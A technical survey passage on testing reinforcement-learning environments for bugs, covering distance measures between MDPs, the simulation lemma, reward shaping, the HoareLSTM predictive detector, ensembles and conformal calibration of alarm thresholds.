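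*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) distinguishes between uncertainty due to the model's ignorance, which more training data can reduce, and uncertainty due to randomness in the environment, which it can't. *One-Step Next-Latent Prediction Is Not a World Model* (2026) calculates the minimum error this randomness causes for a variable that keeps about 0.9 of its value at each step and receives random noise with a variance of about 1. Even an ideal model has a squared error of about 1 when it predicts one step ahead. Sixteen steps ahead, the measured error was 5.1. Comparing one step at a time therefore minimizes the noise but doesn't remove it.

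*STORI* (2025), a benchmark of random environments, concludes that a model must learn a distribution over next states. The tester can then compute the probability of each observed transition under the reference, called its likelihood. A move of +2 has likelihood 0 and is a clear sign of a bug. However, likelihood alone doesn't solve the original problem, because each +1 has likelihood 0.5 whether it was observed in the bugged version or the reference.

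Only the missing −1 reveals the bug, so the tester has to look at many steps together. In the reference, ten moves of +1 in a row have a probability of 1 in 1,024. Alternatively, the tester can fit a second model to the test environment. It would give every +1 a probability of 1, so after ten steps it would assign the data 1,024 times the probability that the reference model does. The average logarithm of this ratio per step is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Ferns and colleagues point out is not a true distance. Here it is log 2 from the test environment to the reference and infinite in the other direction, because the bugged version never produces the −1 that the reference often does.

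Two true distances between probability distributions avoid this problem. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. For the bugged version, it is ½ (|0.5 − 1| + |0.5 − 0|) = 0.5. The Wasserstein distance, which Ferns and colleagues call the Kantorovich metric, is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. Half of the probability has to move from −1 to +1, a distance of 2, so the result is 0.5 × 2 = 1.

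| Test environment | Average error when the model predicts no movement | Total variation | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Always +1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| +1.01 or −0.99 with equal chance | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| As the reference, but +100 on 1% of steps | 1.99 | 0.01 | 1 |

The third row shows why total variation works poorly for continuous states. It treats any two different positions as completely different, so a rounding error in the last digit gives the maximum of 1. The Wasserstein distance accounts for the size of the shift, but it has all the same problems with norms and units. If both environments are deterministic, the Wasserstein distance is the norm in the formula for D, and total variation is the indicator.

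The Wasserstein distance is also slow to compute. On a five-by-five grid, Ferns and colleagues computed their metric 100 to 10,000 times faster with total variation than with the Wasserstein distance, but the faster version was cruder. When later rewards counted heavily, it jumped from merging no states to merging all of them as the tolerance was loosened. Both distances also require many samples of the same action in the same state. If the tester can't reset the environment to a chosen state, those samples have to come from a model.

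### From small differences to scores

*A Taxonomy of Similarity Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2021) separates metrics that compare the structure of two MDPs from metrics that compare performance in them. D compares structure, but someone who wants to trust a benchmark cares about performance. The simulation lemma connects the two. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) traces the lemma to Kearns and Singh's 2002 work on efficient exploration.

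Fix a policy, and let V(s) be its value in the reference, which is the discounted total reward it earns on average from state s. V′(s) is its value in the test environment. Rewards lie between 0 and R_max. Let e_R be the largest difference in reward for any state and action, and e_T the largest total variation between the distributions of next states. The lemma states that, for every s,

|V(s) − V′(s)| ≤ e_R / (1 − γ) + γ e_T R_max / (1 − γ)²

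The proof starts from the fact that a state's value is the immediate reward plus γ times the average value of the next state. Write E for an average over the reference's next states and E′ for an average over the test environment's. Subtracting one value from the other, then adding and subtracting γE′[V], gives

V(s) − V′(s) = (R − R′) + γ (E[V] − E′[V]) + γ E′[V − V′]

The reward difference R − R′ is at most e_R. For E[V] − E′[V], note that V always lies between 0 and R_max / (1 − γ), the value of earning the maximum reward forever. Moving a share e_T of the probability from the best states to the worst can therefore change the average by at most e_T R_max / (1 − γ). Finally, E′[V − V′] can't exceed Δ, the largest value difference in any state. Together these give

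Δ ≤ e_R + γ e_T R_max / (1 − γ) + γΔ

Subtracting γΔ from both sides and dividing by 1 − γ yields the lemma.

Because of the squared term, a small transition error can produce a large difference in value. With γ = 0.99, R_max = 1, perfect rewards and e_T = 0.001, the lemma allows a value difference of 9.9 on a scale from 0 to 100. Lobel and Parr prove a tighter bound, which gives 9.0 for the same numbers, and construct a case that reaches it. In the reference, the agent stays forever in a state with a reward of 1 at every step, but in the other environment it has a small chance at each step, here 0.001, of moving to a state with no reward and no exit. A tester would see this fault about once in 1,000 steps, so a short test could easily miss a bug that lowers the agent's score by 9%.

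The classic bound is looser because its proof counts the same share of probability as diverging again at every step, even after the two environments have already diverged. At e_T = 0.02, it allows a difference of 198, which is meaningless because the scale only goes up to 100. The tighter bound gives 66.

Even the tighter bound is almost useless for a deterministic bug. Bug A sends the agent to the wrong cell every time it tries the affected move, so e_T = 1 and the bound is 99 out of 100, however rarely the agent tries it. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version that replaces the worst case with the average total variation over the states and actions the policy visits. This supports averaging over visited steps, as Nie and colleagues do, but only for the policy that visited them. For example, an average over the always-right agent's steps gives no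 guarantee for an agent that explores the left end of the corridor.

These are all upper limits, and the actual change may be much smaller. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) writes the value difference as a discounted sum of one-step errors along the trajectory, so a bug that raises the score and another that lowers it can cancel. The limits also don't apply directly to a distance measured with a norm. For example, a ball that lands one pixel too far left is very close to the predicted state but may miss the goal.

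### Rewards that differ without changing the best behaviour

Some differences in reward change every score but leave the best policy the same. They arise from reward shaping, which adds extra rewards to guide an agent while it learns. Careless shaping changes the task. Klassen's lecture slides (2016) describe an experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles around the starting point.

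In *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell showed which extra rewards leave the optimal policies unchanged whatever the environment's transitions are. The designer gives each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Any other kind of added reward can change the optimal policies in some environment. The cyclist's reward did not have this form, because a potential would have subtracted on the return half of each circle what it added on the way out.

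Along a trajectory, the potentials of the intermediate states cancel, so after n steps the extra rewards add up to γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). In an endless task with discounting, the first term shrinks to zero, so every policy's score shifts by the same amount, −Φ(s₀).

In the corridor, with γ = 1 and a potential equal to the cell number minus 5, each move to the right earns an extra 1 and each move to the left loses 1. The always-right agent's score rises from 1 to 5, although the best policy is still to go right. Cells 1 to 4 each contribute 1 to the distance, so D = 4, more than twice the value for the two real bugs. Whether this is a false alarm depends on how the environment is used. An agent trained in the shaped corridor would learn the correct behaviour, but its score would not be comparable with scores from the original.

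*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) explains that when episodes end, the guarantee also requires every terminal state to have a potential of zero. A time limit can break the guarantee because it may stop the agent in a state with nonzero potential. If cell 3 had a potential of 10 and all other cells had 0, an agent in cell 3 at the time limit would score 10, and one that reached the goal would score 1. Bahrpeyma (2026) notes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the original reward remains the standard for evaluation in classical shaping. An environment that reports shaped rewards as scores departs from this practice.

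Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, designed a distance that ignores safe shaping. They call it EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, and they intended it for checking reward functions that a program has learned from human data. It first converts each reward function R into a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ]

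S and S′ are states and A is an action, all drawn at random. A potential that raises the reward for leaving s raises the average reward for leaving s by the same amount, so the subtraction removes its effect. The same happens with s′. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen set of transitions, and the distance is √((1 − ρ) / 2). The distance is 0 for reward functions that differ only by shaping or by a positive factor, and 1 for exact opposites.

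By this measure, the shaped corridor is at distance 0 from the original, as intended, but so are the corridors with bugs A and B. Bug B halves the corridor's only nonzero reward, which multiplies the whole reward function by 0.5, and EPIC ignores such scaling. Bug A changes a transition, which EPIC doesn't measure. Yet bug B halves the score of every successful agent, and bug A makes success impossible from cell 1. EPIC is therefore a poor substitute for the reward term in D if the purpose is to protect reported scores. It could still help a tester sort the reward differences that D finds, by separating those that would mislead a learning agent from those that only change the numbers.

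Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) explain in *STARC* why a plain difference between rewards is a poor measure of distance. Multiplying a reward function by 1,000 creates a huge difference without changing how it ranks policies, while flipping the sign of a very small reward function reverses the ranking but barely changes the rewards. They identify exactly three kinds of change that always preserve the ranking: safe shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its average. For example, an action that always gives a reward of 1 is equivalent for ranking policies to one that gives 2 half of the time and 0 otherwise, but a detector that compares single rewards would find an error of 1 at every step.

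EPIC does not correct for rewards moved between outcomes. Skalse and colleagues also prove that a small EPIC distance doesn't limit the worst-case loss, as they define it, from optimising the wrong reward function. Gleave and colleagues prove a separate limit that covers only optimal policies. Skalse and colleagues propose using STARC distances instead, which give both upper and lower bounds on the loss.

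EPIC's random pairs of states include impossible moves, such as a jump from cell 1 to cell 4, which is a drawback when one of the reward functions is a learned model. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that a model gives inaccurate rewards for such moves because its training data contained none. The paper proposes a distance called DARD, which draws next states from the environment's transition function instead. A tester looking for bugs has two transition functions to choose from, and one of them may be wrong.

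## Learning the reference environment's transitions and rewards

A tester who can only play the reference environment in whole episodes can't look up its response to a given state and action, so a model has to predict that response. Nie and colleagues train their model, HoareLSTM, on recordings of one correct program, without any examples of bugs.

### How HoareLSTM works

An agent first plays the reference environment M while the tester records every state, action and reward. The tester then trains a long short-term memory network (LSTM) on these trajectories. An LSTM is a recurrent neural network, which means that it processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a memory, here a list of numbers h, from each step to the next. At step t it combines the current state and action with the previous memory:

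hₜ = LSTM(sₜ, aₜ, hₜ₋₁)

Two output networks, f and g, then predict the next state and the reward from the updated memory:

ŝₜ₊₁ = f(hₜ),  r̂ₜ = g(hₜ)

Training adjusts the parameters θ of all three networks to minimise the sum of the two prediction errors, averaged over the agent's steps in M:

L(θ) = E_M [ |r̂ₜ − R(sₜ, aₜ)| + ‖ŝₜ₊₁ − T(sₜ, aₜ)‖ ]

The recordings supply R and T here, because they contain the reward and next state that M returned at each step.

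After training, the test agent acts in the test environment M′. The tester compares each prediction with what M′ returns, and the average gap is the estimated distance:

d̂(sₜ, aₜ) = α |r̂ₜ − R′(sₜ, aₜ)| + β ‖ŝₜ₊₁ − T′(sₜ, aₜ)‖

D̂(M, M′) = E_M′ [ d̂(s, a) ]

At every step the network receives the state that M′ returned instead of its own last prediction, so its errors in predicting the state don't build up. But this method can miss a slow fault. If a sensor drifts slightly at each step, every new input already contains the earlier drift, so only the latest small change counts as an error. Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, tested similar detectors and found sensor drift easier to detect when the model predicted 10 or 20 steps ahead without correction, while one step worked best for most other sensor faults.

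### Hoare triples

HoareLSTM is named after the Hoare triple, a notation that Tony Hoare introduced in 1969 for reasoning about programs. The triple {P} C {Q} means that if the precondition P is true before the command C runs, the postcondition Q is true after C finishes. In Bounce, P could be "the ball is touching the left wall and moving left", C could be one step of the game, and Q could be "the ball is moving right".

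In HoareLSTM, the current state is the precondition, the agent's action is the command, and the predicted next state and reward are the postcondition. A programmer can sometimes prove that a Hoare triple holds for every state that satisfies its precondition, but the network only generalises from examples, so its postconditions are not guaranteed to be correct.

### Why memory can help

In an MDP, the current state and action are enough to predict what happens next, so the network needs memory only when its input leaves out part of the state. A screenshot of Bounce, for example, shows the ball's position but not its direction, which the network can work out only from earlier screenshots.

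Danesh and Fern measured the benefit of recurrent memory by replacing it in their model with a fixed window of recent observations. They compared the two versions by AUC, the probability that a random faulty step gets a higher score than a random normal one, so guessing gives 50%. Removing the memory lowered the AUC from 89.0% to 78.3% on Acrobot, a two-link pendulum, and from 86.5% to 79.8% on the Ant robot. HoareLSTM may benefit less from memory because it receives the agent's action, whereas these models predicted from past observations alone.

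A network may not use the history it receives. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, studied a model of Push-T, a simulated task in which a pusher moves a T-shaped block. The model predicted the next step about as well from one video frame as from three. Removing all motion from the earlier frames made almost no difference, even on a slippery floor, where the block kept sliding and its past motion would have helped. In the training data the block moved only while the pusher touched it, so the model had little to gain from learning to use past motion.

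### Accurate enough for a verdict

Many reinforcement-learning systems use a learned model for planning, which requires more accuracy than bug detection does. A planner searches for actions with high predicted reward, so it tends to find actions whose reward the model overestimates. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a slightly wrong model can become "dangerously wrong when optimized against".

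Nie and colleagues point out that their model only has to be accurate enough to label a program as correct or broken. The faulty Bounce wall described earlier, which doesn't reverse the ball, makes the velocity wrong by 4. A model that is typically off by 0.3 would still expose this bug, even though it would make a poor simulator because its errors would accumulate over a long game.

The model has to be more accurate to detect subtle bugs. Danesh and Fern changed properties such as gravity, wind and motor power slightly enough that the agent kept working. Averaged over four kinds of model, the AUC was 77% to 83% for these faults, depending on the environment, and 92% to 96% for sensor faults. Rewarding the test agent for finding large prediction gaps can also bring back the planner's problem, because some of those gaps will be the model's own mistakes.

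### Common transitions and correct transitions

A different approach is to learn which transitions are common in the reference and flag the uncommon ones. A density model does this by estimating the joint probability of a state, an action and a next state, which is a product of two factors:

p(s, a, s′) = p(s, a) · p(s′ | s, a)

A density model's score for a transition can be low because the agent rarely takes action a in state s, which depends partly on how the agent plays, or because the environment is then unlikely to move to s′. HoareLSTM predicts s′ from s and a, so it deals only with the probability of that move.

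Suppose the agent that recorded the five-cell corridor moved left only once in 100 steps. A correct move from cell 3 to cell 2 would be rare in the recordings, so a density model might flag it. A predictive model with enough examples would predict cell 2, so the move would not be flagged. A density model can also miss a bug. If the bug takes the agent from one common state to another that should not be reachable in one step, a density model that fits the data only roughly may give this jump a high probability.

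Nie and colleagues compared HoareLSTM with two density models, a Gaussian mixture and a variational autoencoder. The Gaussian mixture describes the data as a sum of bell-shaped distributions, and the variational autoencoder is a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct examples. A third baseline, noisy supervised learning, trains a classifier on transitions from a correct and a broken program. Because nobody has marked where the bug occurs, this method labels every transition from the broken program as a bug, even the normal ones.

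### The Car-Easy experiment

Car-Easy, an early test from 2021, is a small driving game. A car starts near the centre of a square field spanning −10 to 10 in both directions and has to reach a gold star. Each of the four actions changes the car's velocity by 0.2 in one direction, up to a maximum speed of 1 in any direction. In the broken version, the car gets stuck jittering back and forth when it enters the outer rim of the field. The program then limits each component of the velocity to between −0.5 and 0.5, ignores the agent's actions and reverses the car at every step.

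This bug is easy to detect by prediction. If the car is moving right at 0.5, the reference returns a velocity between 0.3 and 0.7, whichever action the agent takes. The broken program returns −0.5, which differs from the reference by at least 0.8.

Nie and colleagues tested two agents, one that drove straight to the star and one that acted at random. Both could easily reach the bug, which is harder in Car-Hard, where bugs occupy only small patches. The methods had to classify individual states, so accuracy is the share of all states that a method classified correctly, precision is the share of flagged states that were bugs, and recall is the share of bug states that it flagged. The table gives percentages averaged over five runs. The baselines received the four previous states as well as the current one, so they had some history too.

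| Method | Straight: accuracy | Straight: precision | Straight: recall | Random: accuracy | Random: precision | Random: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HoareLSTM | 99.3 | 99.0 | 100.0 | 98.5 | 99.6 | 94.1 |
| Noisy supervised learning | 91.0 | 90.3 | 98.6 | 60.3 | 48.0 | 84.6 |
| Variational autoencoder | 83.8 | 84.9 | 95.7 | 69.5 | 51.6 | 86.0 |
| Gaussian mixture | 25.3 | 60.6 | 23.8 | 17.0 | 18.0 | 7.3 |

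The supervised classifier and the autoencoder did much worse with the random agent, mainly because they flagged many normal states. Their averages imply that the car was stuck in roughly three quarters of the tested states with the straight-driving agent, but in only about a third with the random one. Flagging every state would therefore have scored about 75% with the straight-driving agent. The autoencoder's 69.5% with the random agent is hardly better than the 67% or so it would have scored by flagging nothing.

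The supervised classifier performs worse because its labels become less accurate. Labelling a whole recording as a bug is mostly right when the car is stuck for most of it, but when the car mostly drives normally, the classifier gets many near-identical transitions with opposite labels, depending on which program they came from. For the autoencoder, a correct transition can look as unusual as a bug because random driving produces many rare combinations of position, velocity and action. HoareLSTM receives the action and can predict its effect even if the combination is rare.

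The Gaussian mixture's result is odd, because reversing every verdict would have raised its accuracy with the random agent from 17% to 83%. The rule printed in the paper marks a transition as a bug when its probability is high, which would reverse the verdicts, but the paper gives the same rule for the autoencoder. Because the result is unexplained, the mixture's scores are weak evidence against density models in general. The experiment also didn't include a predictive model without memory, so it doesn't separate the benefit of prediction from the benefit of the LSTM's memory.

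### A wider comparison

*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared fifteen detectors in six environments, with ten separately trained agents in each. The table shows six of the detectors. The AUC here compares each step after the fault began with the same step of a fault-free run.

| Detector | What it scores | AUC |
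|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | How rare the state is | 71.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | How far the state is from the average state | 82.7% |
| State autoencoder | How badly the network reconstructs the state | 86.1% |
| Ensemble disagreement | How much several predictions of the next state differ | 86.4% |
| Forward prediction error | Gap between one model's prediction and the observed next state | 91.1% |
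| PEDM | Smallest gap between sampled predictions and the observed next state | 91.7% |

The two detectors that compare a prediction with the observed next state did best, even though the faults weren't especially suited to them. Three of the four fault types altered the recorded observations, for example by adding noise or setting values to zero, which often makes a state look unusual by itself. Only the fourth, a stuck actuator, changed what happened in the environment.

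Mittag and colleagues also tested whether knowing the action helps detection. Adding it to their own detector raised the AUC only from 94.9% to 95.8%, although the detector found bugs about six steps sooner. They attribute the small gain to their agents, which nearly always chose the same action in the same state, so the action added little information. With an agent that drives randomly, as in Car-Easy, a model without the action would have to allow for the outcomes of every possible action, and could miss a bug that produces a similar outcome.

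### Ignorance or a real difference

The main weakness of HoareLSTM is that a bug can take the agent into states that aren't in the training data. Suppose a wall in Bounce lets the ball through. The training data contains many similar situations, so when the ball reaches the wall, the model predicts a bounce, and the error is evidence of a bug. One step later the ball is outside the field, where it never went in the reference, so the model's prediction is unreliable. If the ball keeps flying, errors from such predictions may soon make up most of the measured distance.

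In this case the guesses don't change the verdict, since the program is broken anyway, but they would mislead someone trying to locate the bug. They do more harm when the test environment is correct, because they can cause a false alarm. For example, if the tester trained the model on recordings of an agent that nearly always wins, a test agent that keeps missing the ball will reach states that are rare or absent in those recordings, and the model may predict them wrongly.

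A large prediction error can therefore mean either that the environment has changed or that the transition is hard to predict, as Mittag and colleagues also note. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) deliberately uses the errors of a Dreamer-style model to detect any situation in which a robot needs further training, whether the state is new or the robot has changed. A bug detector, by contrast, has to tell these causes of error apart.

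### Using an ensemble to separate them

A common way to estimate a model's ignorance is to train several models on the same task, with different random starting values and often different samples of the data. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains the idea: the members of such an ensemble converge to the same predictions where they have data and disagree elsewhere. For K models f₁, …, f_K, the average prediction μ and the disagreement u are

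μ(s, a) = (1/K) Σₖ fₖ(s, a)

u(s, a) = (1/K) Σₖ ‖fₖ(s, a) − μ(s, a)‖²

Suppose five models predict the car's next velocity as 0.69, 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.71, and the program returns −0.5. The average prediction is 0.70, so the error is 1.2. That is about 190 times the standard deviation of the predictions (the square root of u), which suggests a real difference. In an unfamiliar state, the predictions might be −0.4, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, with an average of 0.3. If the program again returns −0.5, the error is 0.8, less than twice the standard deviation of 0.44. The tester can't conclude much from this step and should record more of the reference in similar states.

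In Khan and Šiljak's experiment, prediction error responded to changed physics, while disagreement followed how unfamiliar the images were. They trained three models of Push-T and changed the simulation partway through a run. A slippery floor multiplied the one-step prediction error by 2.08 but lowered disagreement to 0.77 times its normal level. A change of lighting, which left the physics untouched, raised disagreement by 13%, more than any physical change they tried.

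Khan and Šiljak present this as a failure of disagreement, because a robot that relies on it would continue confidently across a slippery floor. But for a bug detector that also measures prediction error, high error with low disagreement indicates a changed rule in a familiar situation. The evidence comes from only one task and three lightly trained models.

Khan and Šiljak also found a bug in Push-T itself. The original program set friction in the wrong part of the physics engine, so the contact between pusher and block had no friction in any of the training data. When they switched friction on during a run, prediction error rose by 30% and disagreement by only 7%. A repaired version would therefore register as a real departure from the reference if the ensemble had been trained on the faulty original.

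Models can agree and still be wrong. They usually share a design and much of their data, so they can all make the same mistake. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) found that disagreement ranks prediction errors well only near the training data. In one set of five models, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.678 when a trained agent chose the actions, but 0.027, which is indistinguishable from zero, when actions were random. Disagreement can also mislead over long predictions. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) found that the predictions of some image-based models drift back towards familiar states over 50 steps, so disagreement shrinks even though the predictions are wrong. HoareLSTM is less prone to this because it gets the true state after every step.

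An ensemble can also improve the predictions themselves. Danesh and Fern averaged the errors of five models instead of using one, which raised the AUC by 3 to 8 percentage points in each of their seven environments.

Disagreement doesn't capture randomness in the environment. PEDM, the last detector in the table above, accounts for this randomness by having each member predict a probability distribution. It draws possible next states from these distributions and uses the smallest error between them and the observed next state. For the piece that moves by +1 or −1 at random, either move gets an error near 0 and a move of +2 gets an error near 1. But a program that always moves the piece by +1 would still pass.

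More recordings can't resolve the disagreement if the reference can never reach the state, such as one where the ball is outside the walls. Reaching that state is then evidence of a bug, provided the recordings cover everything the reference can do. A density model is useful for detecting such states. Mittag and colleagues added a density score to their transition-based detector, but it didn't help with the faults they tested and delayed detection by about five steps.

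## Choosing the decision threshold

Even a good model's predictions differ slightly from what a correct environment returns, so a tester has to decide how large a difference counts as a bug. Nie and colleagues use two thresholds. A single transition counts as a bug if its distance from the model's prediction exceeds the step threshold δ, which also sets the test agent's goal. A program is graded as broken if its average distance reaches the environment threshold ν.

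### Setting the thresholds by hand

Nie and colleagues chose δ using the distance-to-self, the distance the detector computes for the reference environment itself. With a perfect model it would be zero. They set δ high enough for every step from the reference to pass and left an automatic method for choosing it to future work. A tester who copies this approach should measure the distance-to-self on episodes the model didn't train on. A network usually predicts its training data better than new data, so a δ based on the training episodes would be too low.

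Nie and colleagues describe ν as the teacher's tolerance for faults. With a higher ν, a program can pass despite small faults, such as a ball that moves slightly too fast. But ν also has to exceed the model's own error, or correct programs would fail. Suppose a model of the five-cell corridor has an average error of 0.1 on the reference. Bug B, which gives a reward of 0.5 instead of 1 at the goal, raises the average by at most 0.125, to 0.225. A teacher who sets ν at 0.25, to leave some margin above 0.1, will miss it.

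An inaccurate model also requires a higher δ. Suppose the model's largest error on the reference is e, and the tester sets δ = e. If a bug changes a transition by b, the model's error may add to that change or cancel part of it, so the measured distance can be as low as b − e. The tester is certain to catch the bug only if b is more than 2e. Bug B changes a transition by 0.5, so its measured distance always exceeds δ when e = 0.2. When e = 0.4, the distance could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, and the tester may miss the bug.

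A rule that lets every reference step pass also depends entirely on the model's worst prediction. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) tested eight detectors on Lunar Lander, using nine kinds of fault that began at step 166 of a 500-step run. One detector, PEDM, the method based on sampled predictions, used its largest error on held-out correct steps as the threshold. It separated faulty from normal steps better than the others, with an average AUC of 87.4%, but it took an average of 272 of the remaining 334 steps to raise an alarm.

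One fault made every change of state 2.2 times as large. PEDM had an AUC of 92.7% on this fault but took 297 steps to raise an alarm. A detector based on summary statistics of recent steps had an AUC of 89.9% and took 27 steps. When the fault applied only while the main engine fired, PEDM never raised an alarm. Its errors on faulty steps were often larger than normal, but rarely larger than its largest error on a correct step.

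Some detectors built on world models avoid a hand-set threshold by using a bound computed from the model's predictions. Another option is to lower δ and accept a known rate of false alarms.

### False alarms over many steps

A false-alarm rate that looks low for one step can be high for an episode. If each step of a correct environment has a 0.1% chance of exceeding δ, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 1,000 steps is

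1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Real steps are not independent. If the model predicts badly whenever the ball is near a corner, false alarms will come in runs. If the overall rate stayed the same but the alarms came in runs of ten, only about 10% of episodes would contain any. The tester therefore can't work out from the per-step rate alone how many correct episodes the detector will flag.

Dividing the target chance of a false alarm per episode by the number of steps gives a per-step limit that works even if the steps are dependent. For a target of 5% and an episode of 1,000 steps, each step may have a false-alarm rate of 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000. But the tester would need far more than 20,000 reference steps to estimate a rate that low, and the threshold would be stricter than necessary if false alarms tend to occur on consecutive steps.

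In *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) train several networks on the reference's transitions. They flag a new transition if every network's error exceeds a chosen percentile of the errors on single reference transitions. Their guarantee applies to each transition separately, so at a false-alarm rate of 1% per transition, nearly every 1,000-step episode from a bug-free environment would contain a flag if the steps were independent.

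### Calibrating on whole episodes

The tester can avoid the problem by treating each episode as one observation. This is an application of conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that set thresholds by ranking new data against held-out data. For a 5% target:

1. Run the test agent in the reference for 99 episodes that played no part in training the model.
2. Score each episode by its largest distance on any step.
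3. Sort the scores and take the 95th smallest as the threshold.
4. Flag a test episode if its largest distance exceeds the threshold.

The threshold can serve directly as δ, because an episode's largest distance exceeds it exactly when at least one step does.

To see why this works, suppose the test environment is correct. Its episode and the 99 reference episodes then make 100 scores from the same source, and the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It exceeds the 95th smallest reference score only if it ranks 96th or higher, which has a probability of 5%. Ties can only lower this figure. In general, for n episodes and a target rate q, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where

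k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − q)⌉

and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, use this rule to detect when a robot is about to fail.

The calculation assumes that the episodes are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the probability of the data, but it assumes nothing about the size or distribution of the model's errors. Steps within an episode are not exchangeable because each depends on what came before, so *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) calibrates on whole trajectories.

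Very small samples don't allow a low target false-alarm rate. A 5% target needs at least 19 episodes, and with exactly 19 the threshold is the largest score. Podolinsky and colleagues had only 12 to 14 successful episodes per calibration on a real robot, so they could not set a threshold for any target below about 7%. Using a plain percentile instead of the formula doesn't solve this, because with 20 episodes the 95th percentile is the 19th smallest score, and a correct episode exceeds it with probability 2 in 21, almost twice the target. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) uses an uncorrected percentile of this kind and treats the stated rate as approximate.

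The 5% is also an average over many possible calibrations, and any single threshold may be too low. When Podolinsky and colleagues calibrated their detector on 14 splits of simulated data, false alarms on new episodes of familiar tasks stayed within the target in only 57% to 71% of the splits. A stricter method they tested certifies, with 90% confidence, both the false-alarm rate and the share of failures caught in time. Its targets held in every split it certified, but it found no acceptable threshold for 4 to 7 of the 14 splits. It also requires examples of failures, because correct episodes alone provide no information about how many bugs a threshold will miss.

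The score can also come from comparing episodes directly, without a learned model. Lee and Shim (2025), in *Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures*, write each episode as a sequence of visited states and count the changes needed to turn one sequence into another. In the corridor, the correct path 1-2-3-4-5 and the path 1-2-3-3-3 caused by bug A differ by two substitutions. Differences between pairs of correct episodes then replace the distance-to-self. This method ignores rewards, so it would miss bug B, and it would work poorly in Bounce, where even two correct episodes follow different paths.

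### From episodes to a verdict on the environment

A tester usually plays several episodes in each environment, which brings back the problem of repeated testing. If each correct episode has an independent 5% chance of being flagged, the chance of at least one flag in 20 episodes is 64%. The tester can again correct for this by calibrating ν on the unit being judged, which here is the group of 20 episodes. This means recording 99 groups of 20 reference episodes, computing the average distance of each group, and setting ν to the 95th smallest average. Recording these 1,980 episodes is feasible for a fast simulator but may not be for a slow one. A teacher who wants to tolerate small faults can then raise ν further.

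The 5% limit on false alarms applies only to faithful copies of the reference. Another student's program may be correct but differ harmlessly, such as in ball speed, so its episodes are not exchangeable with the reference's. To apply the same limit to such programs, the tester would need one score from each of at least 19 different correct programs, more than a teacher is likely to supply in Nie and colleagues' setting.

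### When the test agent changes

A new test agent can invalidate the threshold's calibration even if the environment is correct. Mittal and Gupta (2026) showed this in *Calibrated for Which Policy?* with a world model of a robot arm and 192 recorded transitions. They kept the model and recordings fixed and changed only how often they sampled large movements, which the model predicted less accurately. A threshold calibrated to pass 90% of transitions in a sample of mostly small movements passed only 55.0% in a sample of mostly large ones, so the false alarm rate rose from 10% to 45%.

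Mittal and Gupta corrected this by giving each calibration transition a weight equal to how much more often it occurs under the new agent:

w(s, a) = (new frequency of s / old frequency of s) × (new probability of a in s / old probability of a in s)

With these weights, the threshold passed 91% of transitions. The correction made the calibration less precise, because the 500 weighted transitions carried only about as much information as 73 unweighted ones. It also doesn't work if the new agent does something the old one never did, since there are no transitions of that kind to reweight.

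A bug tester can more simply run the new agent in the reference and calibrate again. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) notes that every policy update violates exchangeability, so the tester should repeat the calibration after each round of training. Nie and colleagues also readjusted δ after each round, though by hand. The agent must stop learning before the calibration, or it will behave differently in the two environments. If the agent has learned to seek out situations that the model predicts poorly, it will produce large errors in the reference too, which will raise the new threshold. The higher threshold keeps false alarms down but makes small bugs harder to detect.

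### How many flags are correct

A low false-alarm rate doesn't mean that most flags are correct. Suppose 50 of 1,000 environments are buggy, and a detector catches 90% of them and flags 5% of the correct ones. It flags 45 buggy environments and about 48 correct ones, so only 49% of its flags are right. For a share of buggy environments π, recall r and false-alarm rate q, the proportion of correct flags is

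πr / (πr + (1 − π)q)

With recall fixed at 90%, this gives:

| Buggy environments | Correct flags at 5% false alarms | Correct flags at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 48% |
| 5% | 49% | 83% |
| 25% | 86% | 97% |
| 50% | 95% | 99% |

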